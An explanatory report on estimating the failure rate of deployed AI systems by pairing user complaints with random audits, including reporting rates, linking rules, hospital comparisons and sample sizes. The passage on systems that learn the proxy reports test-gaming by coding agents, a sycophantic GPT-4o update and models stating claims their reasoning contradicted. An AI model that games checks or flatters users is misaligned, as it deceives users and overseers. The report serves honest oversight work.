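# Estimating how often a deployed AI system fails by pairing user complaints with random audits

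## What complaints and random audits each measure

An AI system in public use, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent, produces far more responses than its operator can check. The operator can estimate how often those responses are bad from two sources, user complaints and random audits. Users complain by pressing a thumbs-down button, filling in a feedback form or writing to support. In a random audit, reviewers judge each response in a random sample. Complaints take little effort to collect and come in all the time, but users report only some of the failures they meet, and some of what they report is not a failure. An audit covers both reported and unreported failures, but it requires a lot of reviewing. Comparing the two also gives the share of failures that users report, which neither source contains alone.

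Other fields have made such comparisons for decades. Criminologists compare police records with surveys that ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects, and city governments collect reports of fallen trees and unheated flats. Both have had to work out how far to trust the number of reports.

### Terms and a worked example

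An output is one response or one completed task of the system, and it is the unit that auditors sample, reviewers judge and users complain about. A failure is an output that breaks a written standard, as determined by the audit's review procedure. The prevalence of failures, p, is their share of all outputs in a period. Social media platforms use the word slightly differently. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence for Pinterest as the share of views that went to content violating a policy, so a post with a thousand views counts a thousand times as much as a post with one. An AI output usually has a single reader, so this report counts every output once.

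A complaint is any voluntary report by a user that an output was bad. Several reports about the same output count as one complaint. The complaint rate is the number of complaints, justified or not, divided by the number of outputs. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of complaints that review confirms as failures, so multiplying the number of complaints by the PPV gives the number of confirmed complaints. The reporting rate, r, is the share of failures that draw a complaint. PPV and the reporting rate are easy to confuse because both have confirmed complaints as the numerator, but the denominator is all complaints for PPV and all failures for the reporting rate.

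In an invented example, a system produces 1,000,000 outputs in a month and draws 2,000 complaints. Auditors check 4,000 outputs at random and find 80 failures, a prevalence of 2%, which implies about 20,000 failures in the month. Reviewers check 500 of the complaints at random and confirm 200, a PPV of 40%, which implies that about 800 of the 2,000 complaints would be confirmed.

There are two ways to count the outputs that both failed and drew a complaint. Starting from the complaint log, they are the complaints times the PPV. Starting from the failures, they are the failures times the reporting rate. Since both routes lead to the same outputs,

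complaints × PPV = reporting rate × failures

and, with failures equal to p times the number of outputs N,

r = (complaints × PPV) / (p × N) = (2,000 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 1,000,000) = 800 / 20,000 = 4%.

The whole month then looks like this:

| | Failure | Not a failure | All outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| No complaint | 19,200 | 978,800 | 998,000 |
| All outputs | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

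The complaint rate of 0.2% differs from the failure rate by a factor of ten. By the same identity, the complaint rate equals p × r / PPV, so it differs from the prevalence p by a factor of r / PPV. The two match only when the reporting rate r equals the PPV, and there is no reason to expect that.

The identity is exact for the true values, but the 80 and the 200 come from samples, so the 4% has a margin of error. The division also gives a reporting rate only if both sides refer to the same outputs and use the same standard. That condition fails if many of this month's complaints concern last month's outputs, or if complaint reviewers are stricter than audit reviewers.

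### What a doubled complaint count can mean

Suppose the next month also brings 1,000,000 outputs but 4,000 complaints, so the complaint rate doubles. Three different changes could each account for the whole increase.

| | Failures | Reporting rate | Confirmed complaints | Unfounded complaints | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audited month | 20,000 | 4% | 800 | 1,200 | 40% |
| More failures | 70,000 | 4% | 2,800 | 1,200 | 70% |
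| More reporting | 20,000 | 14% | 2,800 | 1,200 | 70% |
| More unfounded complaints | 20,000 | 4% | 800 | 3,200 | 20% |

The log shows 4,000 complaints in all three cases. Reviewing a few hundred of them would reveal a surge of unfounded complaints, because the PPV would fall to 20%, but it would not distinguish between the other two explanations. The log and the PPV would be the same whether the system failed three and a half times as often or users became three and a half times as likely to report a failure, perhaps because someone made the feedback button bigger. Reviewing complaints gives only the product of the reporting rate and the number of failures, which is 2,800 here, and any pair of values with that product fits. Twice the complaints means twice the failures only if the reporting rate and the PPV both stayed the same. A flat count doesn't show that failures are steady either,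 since they may have doubled while the reporting rate halved.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, analyse this problem formally for New York's 311 line, through which residents report problems to the city. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few fallen trees or residents who seldom call. Liu and colleagues prove that a report log without duplicates can't distinguish between these explanations, a difficulty known as the benchmark problem. They therefore use the duplicates. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the rate of further reports about it shows how readily people there report. They found that some neighbourhoods report three times as quickly as others, even for similar incidents. This method mostly fails for AI systems because a chat response has only one reader, so duplicate complaints about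 the same failure are rare. A random audit can instead establish which failures occurred.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, similarly warns users of its adverse event database that the reports are unverified, that some are duplicates and that they cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs. In slides on the same reports, the FDA says that publicity and the time a product has been on the market can affect reporting without any change in the drug. The notice on the public dashboard, which the Association of Immunization Managers quotes in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, also warns against using the reports to assess changes in event rates over time or to compare products.

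Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run into this difficulty too. In August 2025 a routing bug began to affect about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first user reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and two days later the share of requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour. Negative reports spiked on August 29, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. Anthropic had similar trouble in March and April 2026, when three separate changes made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse for different users at different times. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes the early complaints as hard to tell from ordinary variation, and the company's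 evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

In that case users were right, and their specific, reproducible reports finally let engineers find the faults. Complaints can also be informative in bulk. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits of AI, cites an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. The complaint log is therefore useful for locating problems, but it is a weaker measure of how common they are. Dobi and colleagues observe that across Pinterest's policies prevalence correlates only weakly with user reports, even confirmed ones. They give no coefficient, and the weakness may partly be noise, since rare categories draw few reports. But differences in reporting rates between policies would also weaken the correlation.

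### What an audit misses

Although only an audit reveals the number of failures, the expense of auditing is one reason for an operator not to ignore complaints. In the example, reviewers read 4,000 outputs to find 80 failures, or fifty outputs for each failure. Boxer notes in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Compliant Data* that inspecting a large random sample of New York's buildings would yield the true rate of heating failures, but that researchers turn to indirect methods because such inspections are expensive.

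Random audits are much more likely to miss rare failures. If a serious kind of failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a month with one million outputs will have about 100 of them. An audit of 4,000 outputs will contain 0.4 on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9999 to the power of 4,000, or about 67%. If the audit finds none, the prevalence is below roughly 3/4,000, or 0.075%, with 95% confidence, but that could still mean as many as 750 such failures in the month. For the same reason, Meta, which estimates prevalence on Facebook and Instagram by reviewing samples of content views, publishes only an upper limit for its rarest violations.

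Some AI failures are this rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They estimated that severe forms occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, gives a range from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, depending on the domain.

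Larger samples help, and reviewing has become cheaper. Dobi and colleagues label sampled content with a language model, which they report costs less than a tenth as much as human review. They also sample risky content more heavily and then reweight the results. Even so, they label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for a single policy to detect relative week-to-week changes of 5 to 6.5%.

Audits are also slow to reveal a sudden fault. The example's 4,000 draws, spread evenly over the month, come to about 133 a day, or five or six an hour. If a fault spoiled 16% of outputs for one hour, that hour's draw would include about one of them, and nobody would notice. If a fault spoiled 0.8% of outputs all month, the audit would find about 32 failures on top of the expected 80. The increase would be clear by the end of the month, but during the month it would amount to only about one extra failure a day.

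Users who complain provide the evidence themselves, but auditors need permission to see other users' conversations. Meta's figures leave out private conversations. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers may look at conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, and the company gives this as one reason it took so long to find the 2025 bugs.

### Systems that learn the proxy

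Developers train and select AI systems using indirect signals of task performance, such as user approval or whether a program passes its tests. A system can get better at producing these signals without getting better at the task, in which case easily collected measures of quality improve even though the outputs do not.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after training that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But it flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. The company thinks the user feedback probably amplified the shift, though it also blames other changes made at the same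 time. It defends the feedback as a signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That may well be true, but it concerns PPV, the share of complaints that are justified, which can be high even when users report almost none of the failures.

For code, the proxy for correctness is the test suite. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting programs that game their tests instead of solving the problem, found such programs from all three proprietary coding agents in its main comparison, including on problems with unambiguous specifications. A user who sees the tests pass has little reason to complain.

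Training that rewards the absence of complaints can succeed by reducing either failures or the rate at which users report them, and confirmed complaints fall by the same amount either way. Some failures attract praise. The Decoder reported that, in the study of Claude conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to undermine the user's judgement received more thumbs-up than average.

A month of deployment has no complete record of correct answers to count failures against, as a benchmark often does. Users ask a million different things, many without a single right answer, so someone has to examine an output to learn whether it failed. Reviewers can estimate the failure rate across the million by examining a few thousand outputs chosen at random, provided they judge whether the system did the task. If they only check whether the tests passed or whether the answer reads pleasantly,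 a system that has learned to satisfy those checks without doing the task will fool them as it fools the users.

### Two uses of the comparison

Once an operator has both sources, they can serve two purposes, which call for very different assumptions.

One use of complaints is to sharpen the estimate for the period that the audit covered. If reviewers check all 2,000 complaints rather than 500, they can identify about 800 failures directly, and the audit has to estimate only the 19,200 or so that nobody reported. Epidemiologists do this with capture-recapture methods, which estimate a total from the overlap of incomplete lists. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, combine routine reports of breast cancer recurrence in Atlanta with a random sample of 200 patients' records. Their method needs no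 assumption about how cases get into the routine reports, because the random sample corrects for any bias in which cases are reported. The gain in precision is slight at a reporting rate of 4% and grows as users report more.

The other use is projection, which means estimating failures in a month, country or user group that had no audit. It is reliable only if people report failures at the same rate as in the last audit. Suppose the following month brings 3,000 complaints, and a new review again finds a PPV of 40%. That makes 1,200 confirmed complaints, and dividing by the 4% reporting rate gives 30,000 failures, 50% more than in the audited month. If the reporting rate had actually risen to 6%, the true figure would still be 20,000, and neither the complaint log nor the review of complaints would reveal the error.

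## Defining a failure and linking complaints to outputs

The reporting rate is the number of confirmed complaints divided by the number of failures, so an operator first has to decide what counts as one failure and which complaints belong to it. These decisions can change the rate severalfold even when the system and its users behave the same. If the operator changes either decision between two audits, the rate will change too, and users will appear to have become more or less willing to complain.

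### The unit, the standard and the categories

A session contains several messages, and a coding agent may exchange dozens with a user over one task. Suppose the million outputs in the earlier invented example are messages, in 100,000 sessions of ten messages each. The 20,000 failed messages fall in 8,000 of those sessions, and the 800 confirmed complaints each concern a different session. Counting by message gives a prevalence of 2% and a reporting rate of 4%. Counting by session gives a prevalence of 8% and a reporting rate of 800/8,000, or 10%. A session counts as a failure if any of its messages failed, and as a reported failure if the user complained about any of those messages, so a session that counts as reported may contain several unreported failures.

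Failures can be counted per response or per task, as long as complaints are counted the same way. Matching them takes care because a thumbs-down usually applies to one response, while a support email tends to describe a whole task. Some failures also appear only at the task level. For example, each step a coding agent takes may look reasonable, but the finished program may still not run. The single response is therefore the natural unit for a chat assistant, and the completed task is the natural unit for an agent. An operator that runs both should keep separate rates.

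The written standard has an equally large effect. Suppose it first covers only wrong and unsafe answers, and the operator then extends it to answers that ignore the requested format. Users submit the same complaints as before, but failures might rise from 20,000 to 50,000. Because users seldom complain about formatting, confirmed complaints rise only from 800 to 1,100. The reporting rate drops from 4% to 2.2%, and the PPV rises from 40% to 55% because some complaints that reviewers used to reject now count.

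Failure categories can be inconsistent when users assign them to complaints and reviewers assign them to audited outputs. A user who receives an invented citation may tick "not helpful" on the feedback form, whereas an auditor would file the same output under factual errors. The reporting rate then comes out too low for factual errors and too high for unhelpful answers. It is safer to have reviewers assign the category in both cases, based on the output itself, and to treat the user's choice as a hint.

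### Which complaints count

Some complaints arrive days or weeks after the output, so the measured reporting rate depends on how long the operator keeps counting. If 600 of the 800 confirmed complaints come within a day of the output, 720 within a week and all 800 within 30 days, the rate is 3%, 3.6% or 4% depending on which cutoff the operator uses. The counting window should start at the time of each output and be the same length for all of them. If the operator instead closes the log at the end of the month, users have had a month to complain about an output from the first day but only a few hours to complain about one from the last. Lengthening the window catches more complaints but delays the estimate by the same number of days.

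Duplicate complaints raise the estimated failure rate unless the operator merges them. But if a user complains about a response, asks for a new one and complains about that too, merging all complaints from the account would lose one, even though the two complaints are about different outputs.

Some complaints don't identify an output, such as an email saying the assistant has been getting worse since Tuesday. Suppose 300 of these arrive in addition to the 2,000 complaints in the log. If none of them concerns an additional failure, the reporting rate stays at 4%. If 40% do, as with the other complaints, the rate is 920/20,000, or 4.6%, and if all of them do, it is 5.5%. An operator who only wants to project from one month to the next can exclude these complaints, provided it does so in both months and they make up a steady share of the total.

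Under a loose rule, a complaint counts if the output it refers to failed for any reason. Under a strict rule, it counts only if the user complained about the fault that the reviewers found. If they found an invented citation, for example, a complaint about the answer's tone would not count. The strict rule gives a lower rate and suits estimates for a particular kind of failure, but it can't be applied to a thumbs-down without text.

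### Patients and events in Dutch hospitals

A study of Dutch hospitals shows how much the linking rule can matter. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, started from 5,375 patient records that nurses and physicians had already reviewed in 14 hospitals. Nurses had screened the records for 18 triggers, such as an unplanned return to the operating room. Two physicians had then independently checked the flagged records for adverse events, meaning unintended injuries that were caused by care rather than illness and led to disability, death or a longer stay. The physicians found 498 adverse events in 441 patients.

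The researchers then searched for the same events in the hospitals' staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. These four sources contained 10,668 reports from 2004. The researchers excluded 1,236 that were anonymous, concerned no specific patient or dealt with events of the previous year, which left 9,432.

The researchers first matched reports to records by hospital, registration number, date of birth and sex, and found 422 reports about 348 of the sampled patients. Of those patients, 62 had suffered an adverse event. The researchers then compared what each report described with what the physicians had found. A report counted if it plausibly described the same event or a related one, such as a mistake that later led to the injury. The wording did not have to match, since relatives and doctors describe events differently. A complaint about how the doctors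 communicated did not count if the adverse event was a wrong dose. The researchers discussed the comparisons among themselves and had a physician verify them.

Only 18 of the 498 events (3.6%) passed this test. They belonged to 16 patients, so the result can be compared with what the researchers would have found if they had checked only the patient's identity.

| Linking rule | Harmed patients counted as reported | Reporting rate | PPV |
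| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any report about the same patient | 62 of 441 | 14.1% | 62 of 348 (17.8%) |
| A report about the same event | 16 of 441 | 3.6% | 16 of 348 (4.6%) |

The lower row gives the sensitivity (the medical term for the reporting rate) and PPV published by Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues. The upper row follows from their counts. Linking by patient makes the reporting rate about four times too high, and the error would carry over into any projection. For example, dividing 16 properly confirmed patients by 14.1% would give about 114 harmed patients instead of 441.

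Many of the false links are coincidences. Among the 4,934 patients without an adverse event, 286 (5.8%) had a report. At that rate, about 26 of the 441 harmed patients would have had a report for unrelated reasons. The actual number with only unrelated reports was 46, perhaps because harmed patients stay longer and so have more occasions for a report. An AI operator who links complaints to failures by account will probably see more false links. Someone who sends a thousand messages a month will meet more failures and have more occasions to complain, so the same account will often have a failure and an unrelated complaint.

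Duplicates would inflate the rate here too, because the 18 events drew 23 reports, and counting reports instead of events would have given 4.6%. Staff reported 10 of the events and patients or their relatives reported 9, with one event reported by both groups. Capture-recapture methods use this kind of overlap. (In one passage the paper gives 14 events for patients, but only 9 fits the total of 18.) Counting only the events reported by patients or their relatives, the nearest equivalent to users of an AI system, gives a rate of about 1.8%.

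Most of the reports were about something other than an adverse event, which is why the PPV was only 4.6%, but many of them may still have been justified. The hospitals gave patients no definition and invited them to complain about anything, and they asked staff to report near misses as well as injuries.

The rate for Dutch hospital patients in general may not be 3.6%, because the sample overrepresented patients who died. It included 200 discharged patients per hospital and up to 200 who had died there, so nearly half of the records belonged to people who died. The published figure is an unweighted share of the events found, so it does not correct for this. If families complain more often after a death, the rate among all patients would be lower. The reported events were more severe on average, at 5.33 against 4.49 on a seven-point scale, but there were only 18 of them, so the difference could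 be due to chance.

The time window has the opposite effect and lowers the rate. The researchers removed complaints about events in 2003, but they had no access to complaints filed in 2005 about care in 2004, and formal complaints and claims tend to come late. A report of a December event had to be filed within a few weeks at most to be included. Excluding the anonymous reports had a smaller effect. Even if all 1,236 excluded reports had been usable and had matched as often as the rest, the rate would have been about 4.1%.

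### Harm that hospital staff did not count as harm

The Dutch researchers applied one definition to the records and compared the results with reports that people had made under many other definitions. Hospitals in two American investigations most often said they had missed the events that reviewers found because staff did not think those events should be reported.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, is an example of linking by event. Physicians found 302 harmful events in the records of 780 randomly sampled patients who were on Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, and were discharged in October 2008. For each event, the office told the hospital which patient and stay were involved, described what had happened, and asked whether an incident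 reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

Hospital administrators said that staff had probably not regarded 62% of all the events as reportable, because staff saw no obvious error, the side effect was expected, the harm was slight, or such events happened all the time. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed in this case. The office calculated that reporting those too would have raised the reporting rate to 38%. Staff reported 14% of what the inspector general called harm, but a little over a third of what they themselves would have called reportable. Administrators at the 34 hospitals with a captured event said they wanted staff to report every instance of harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

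The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. It used a deliberately broad definition of harm, which according to BenefitsPRO (2025) covered any undesirable clinical outcome, however slight or unavoidable, that resulted from care or a failure to provide care and not from the underlying disease. Reviewers found 299 such events among 770 patients, the office reports in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Hospitals responded for 266 of the events and had captured 94 of those, or 35%. They had not captured 49%, and the office could not tell whether they had captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

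The capture rate therefore lies between about 35%, if hospitals missed all the unclear events, and 51%, if they captured all of them. Including the 33 events for which no hospital responded widens the range to 31–57%. Much of this uncertainty probably arose because the hospitals answered in 2023 about events from 2018. An operator that links complaints while its logs are fresh can avoid most of it.

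Hospitals gave reasons for the missed events similar to those they gave before. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists them from the full report. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness. For 16%, recording such events was not standard practice (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). Hospitals thought their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events. Some hospitals required a report only for serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

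The share of missed events fell from 86% to 49% between the two studies, which the HHS Office of Inspector General thinks suggests improvement. Some of the drop may come from a change in what the office counted. In 2012 it asked about incident reporting systems, and in 2025 it asked about incident reporting "or other surveillance systems". Of the 94 events captured in the 2025 study, hospitals had found 54% by reviewing medical records and 40% by real-time monitoring, neither of which depends on anyone deciding to file a report. The 2012 study also accepted some such sources, including infection-tracking logs, so it is hard to say how much of the change is real. An AI operator would create the same problem by adding automatically flagged conversations to its complaint log and comparing the new total with last year's.

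*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* recommends that federal agencies agree on common definitions and a taxonomy of harm. The agencies concurred, but the inspector general's office still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. Common definitions would help, though they don't settle every case. One hospital failed to report an infection to a national registry because staff believed the patient had it on arrival, but the inspector general's physicians concluded that it had developed more than three days later.

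### What users call bad and what reviewers call bad

Hospital staff at least share a profession with the people who review their records, but users of a consumer product may never have seen the standard reviewers use to judge their complaints.

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about this gap on October 5, 2021. According to the email, included in his *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Of those, 1% reported it, and 2% of the reports led Instagram to take the content down. Out of 10,000 users, that is 5,100 with a bad experience, 51 who reported one and about one removal.

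There were 5,100 failures by the users' own standard, and the reporting rate was 1%. Only about one of the 51 reports was justified under the company's rules, if removal is a fair sign of that, which gives a PPV of 2%. The reporting rate under the company's rules is unknown because, as Béjar told Zuckerberg, nobody knew how many of the 5,100 experiences broke them. Béjar suspected that the rules might cover only a single-digit percentage of what was harming people. If 1% of the experiences broke a rule, there were 51 violations and users successfully reported one, a rate of 2%. If 9% did, there were 459 violations and the rate was 0.2%.

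The email also gives a figure of 0.02%, or one removal per 5,100 bad experiences. This is a reasonable measure of how rarely a bad experience ends in a removal, but it is not a reporting rate, because removals are judged by the company's standard and bad experiences by the users'. An AI operator would wrongly mix standards in the same way if it calculated a reporting rate by dividing the complaints that trained reviewers confirm by the failures found in a satisfaction survey.

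Béjar illustrated the gap with a post about cars by his 16-year-old daughter. Someone commented that she should get back to the kitchen, which upset her deeply but did not come close to breaking a rule. Fortune (2023) reported from his later Senate testimony that even vulgar sexual messages to children do not necessarily break Instagram's rules.

The survey figures count people, so someone with five bad experiences in a week appears once. Béjar does not explain in the email where the 1% and the 2% come from. He warns in his notes that the percentages for teenagers in the same email are calculated from the wrong base. Instagram asked for people's age only if they had reported a bad experience, so the figure of 24.4% for 13- to 15-year-olds who received unwanted advances is a share of those users, not of everyone that age. An older company survey let people answer that something had happened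 more than seven days ago, because without that option they tended to report older experiences as having happened in the past week.

According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, Meta's detailed study of bad experiences covered almost 240,000 users and 22 kinds of harm. In slides from that study, Instagram staff noted that the company's surveys, user reports and app store reviews were hard to compare (Instagram, 2024).

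Meta rejected the suggestion that surveys of users' perceptions conflict with its prevalence figures, which count content that breaks its rules. A spokesman said the company found both useful and acted on both, and pointed out that the survey had not given people a precise definition of an unwanted advance. Using both measures is sensible because a platform can reduce violations without making its users any happier, and it needs to know if that happens. But each measure requires its own reporting rate. For AI outputs, an operator that wants a rate by the users' standard can ask the users who received a random sample of outputs whether each one was bad, since a reviewer can't answer for them.

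### A procedure for linking

An operator that judges by a written standard can link its complaints as follows.

1. Before drawing the audit sample, fix the unit, the standard, the categories and the length of the complaint window, and give the standard a version number.
2. Attach an identifier to every output and have every feedback button and form record it.
3. For each output in the audited period, collect the complaints that arrive within the window, whatever month they arrive in.
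4. If a complaint has no identifier, search that user's recent outputs. Link it only if its text plausibly describes one of them, and otherwise count it as unlinked.
5. Merge complaints that name the same output.
6. Mix the outputs that drew complaints with the random sample and have the same reviewers judge them all without knowing which are which. For rates by kind of failure, let the reviewers read the complaint afterwards and check whether it concerns the fault they found.
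7. Calculate the reporting rate twice, once as if no unlinked complaint concerned an additional failure and once as if all of them did.

The mixing in step 6 is needed because the two sets of outputs may overlap too little on their own. If 0.2% of outputs draw a complaint, a random sample of 4,000 contains about eight of them, too few to show whether complaint reviewers and auditors apply the standard in the same way.

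Reviewers' and users' definitions of a failure can still diverge after the first audit, as reviewers change or users come to expect more. The most direct check is to keep a few hundred old outputs and have reviewers judge them again at each audit, without seeing the earlier verdicts. If reviewers called 30% of them failures last year and 40% now, they are applying a stricter standard, even if its text has not changed. A reporting rate that falls while the PPV rises also suggests that reviewers are counting more things as failures, since more frequent reporting would normally raise both. If the PPV falls and the rejected complaints keep describing the same problem, users are probably objecting to something the standard leaves out. A growing share of unlinked complaints more often results from a change in the product, such as a new feedback form that no longer records which response the user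 was looking at.

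## Drawing the audit sample

After settling the standard and the linking rules, the operator chooses which outputs the reviewers will read. This sample can represent the whole period if it meets four conditions. It must come from a list of every output in the period. Each output on the list must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. That chance must not depend on whether anyone complained. Finally, the operator must draw the sample after the complaint window has closed.

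*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets similar conditions for disease testing and calls a random sample of this kind an anchor stream. In its example, residents of a retirement community can volunteer for a test on Monday mornings. The volunteers tend to be people who think they are at risk, so their results are a poor guide to the whole community. After voluntary testing closes for the day, staff draw a random sample from the full list of residents and test those people too. If residents knew earlier that they had been picked, some might skip the voluntary test. The two sources would then no longer be independent, and capture-recapture estimates require independence. Nearly everyone selected must also agree to the test.

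Drawing the audit sample early can affect complaints, even though users don't know which conversations were picked. If auditors find a failure on the second day and the operator contacts the user, a complaint that would have arrived on the tenth day may never come. Waiting avoids this, but users delete conversations in the meantime. One solution is to give every output a secret random number when the system produces it, keep copies of the selected outputs where privacy rules allow, and leave them unread until the complaint window closes.

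### Outputs missing from the list

Suppose users delete 3% of a month's outputs before the draw, and auditors find a prevalence of 1.75% in the rest. If none of the deleted outputs were failures, the overall prevalence is 1.7%, and if all of them were, it is 4.7%. Both extremes are unlikely, but a small gap in the list can change the result a lot when failures are rare.

Privacy rules usually remove much more than 3%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI describe a large recent audit of this type in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user turns uniformly at random from ChatGPT traffic, about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, and had a language model grade the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, mainly to test whether they could predict these rates before a model's release. They left out users who had not allowed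 OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. For technical reasons they also left out conversations with file attachments, so their rates could not include failures in reading an attached spreadsheet, for example. They note that their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

An operator with such exclusions has to apply them to the complaints as well. Suppose 30% of the million outputs in the running example are excluded from the audit, and the other 700,000 contain 14,000 failures. Dividing all 800 confirmed complaints by 14,000 gives a reporting rate of 5.7%. If excluded users behave like the rest, only about 560 of those complaints concern the 700,000 outputs, and dividing 560 by 14,000 brings the rate back to 4%.

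Feedback buttons can skew the list from which the audit sample is drawn. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), pressing thumbs up or thumbs down on claude.ai shares the conversation with the company. If an operator adds conversations shared this way to its list but must leave out the same users' other chats, the list will overrepresent outputs with complaints.

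Some operators save a session only if a user or an automatic filter has flagged it. The audit then cannot select an unflagged failure, and no later correction can recover it.

Outside researchers usually have no list of outputs to sample from, so they must find a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had newer models write new answers in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT's actual traffic. Williams and colleagues report a version of the test in which the WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the same method was applied to recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found errors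 about 37 times larger for six categories linked to agentic work, which is scarce in WildChat.

Anthropic has instead run outsiders' questions on its own traffic. For studies of how people use Claude, it drew separate samples of about 250,000 conversations each for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the samples came from a fixed window in April and May 2026 and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. The company published the window only afterwards, which made it harder for anyone to plant conversations in the sample. It gave the researchers descriptions of groups of similar conversations and left out any group that was too small. Leaving out small groups protects users, but an audit that did the same would lose its rarest failures.

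### Many outputs from one user

Suppose one customer runs a script that produces 50,000 of the month's million outputs, and 15,000 of these fail. The other users have 5,000 failures among 950,000 outputs. A random sample of outputs correctly estimates the prevalence at 2%, even though three quarters of the failures come from one account. If the operator instead samples one output per user, the customer contributes at most one output to the audit and the estimate falls to about 0.5%, assuming that failures are no more common among the other heavy users.

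Sampling by user is a reasonable way to measure what a typical person experiences. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic took a random sample of one million conversations and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of the roughly 38,000 chats that sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The filter gives frequent users less weight in these rates than they have in Claude's traffic. To estimate the total number of failures from a sample of one output per user, an operator has to multiply each result by that user's number of outputs.

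### How many outputs to review

If auditors draw n outputs at random and a share p of all outputs are failures, the number of failures in the sample has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p). The standard error divided by the mean is called the relative standard error:

relative standard error = √(np(1 − p)) / (np) = √((1 − p) / (np))

The estimated number of failures in the month is the sample count times a constant, so its relative standard error is the same. Solving for n shows how many outputs the auditors need for a target precision e:

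n = (1 − p) / (p × e²)

To estimate a prevalence of 2% with a relative standard error of 10%, auditors need to check 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.01) = 4,900 outputs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they need to check 99,900. For rare failures, the relative standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of failures found, so auditors need to find about 100 failures to get it down to 10%, however rare the failures are. Halving the error requires four times as many outputs.

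The total number of outputs hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A sample of 4,900 is about as precise for ten million outputs as for one million. The error shrinks noticeably only when the sample is a sizeable share of the list. The finite population correction accounts for this by multiplying the error by about √(1 − n/N), where n is the sample size and N is the total number of outputs.

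In the running example, auditors found 80 failures in 4,000 outputs, so the relative standard error is 11%. The 95% interval around the month's estimated 20,000 failures runs from about 15,700 to 24,300. Comparing two months is harder because both estimates have sampling error. With 4,000 outputs audited in each month, the prevalence has to change by about 0.6 percentage points, nearly a third of its value, for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

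Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The model presented information as true while its reasoning indicated otherwise in 322 of every 100,000 responses. That would be about 2,260 cases in the sample, with a relative standard error of 2%. They found prohibited extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 responses, or about 32 cases, with a relative standard error of 18%. So even 700,000 conversations give only a rough estimate for the rarest categories.

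The draws should also cover the whole period. For the earlier models, Williams and colleagues found that many misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week than between successive models, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. An audit of a single week could therefore give a precise but wrong estimate for the quarter.

### Categories with no failures found

If auditors find no failures of some kind, the formula for the standard error is useless, because it gives zero. They can still calculate how common such failures might be. The chance that n random outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest prevalence that an empty sample leaves plausible:

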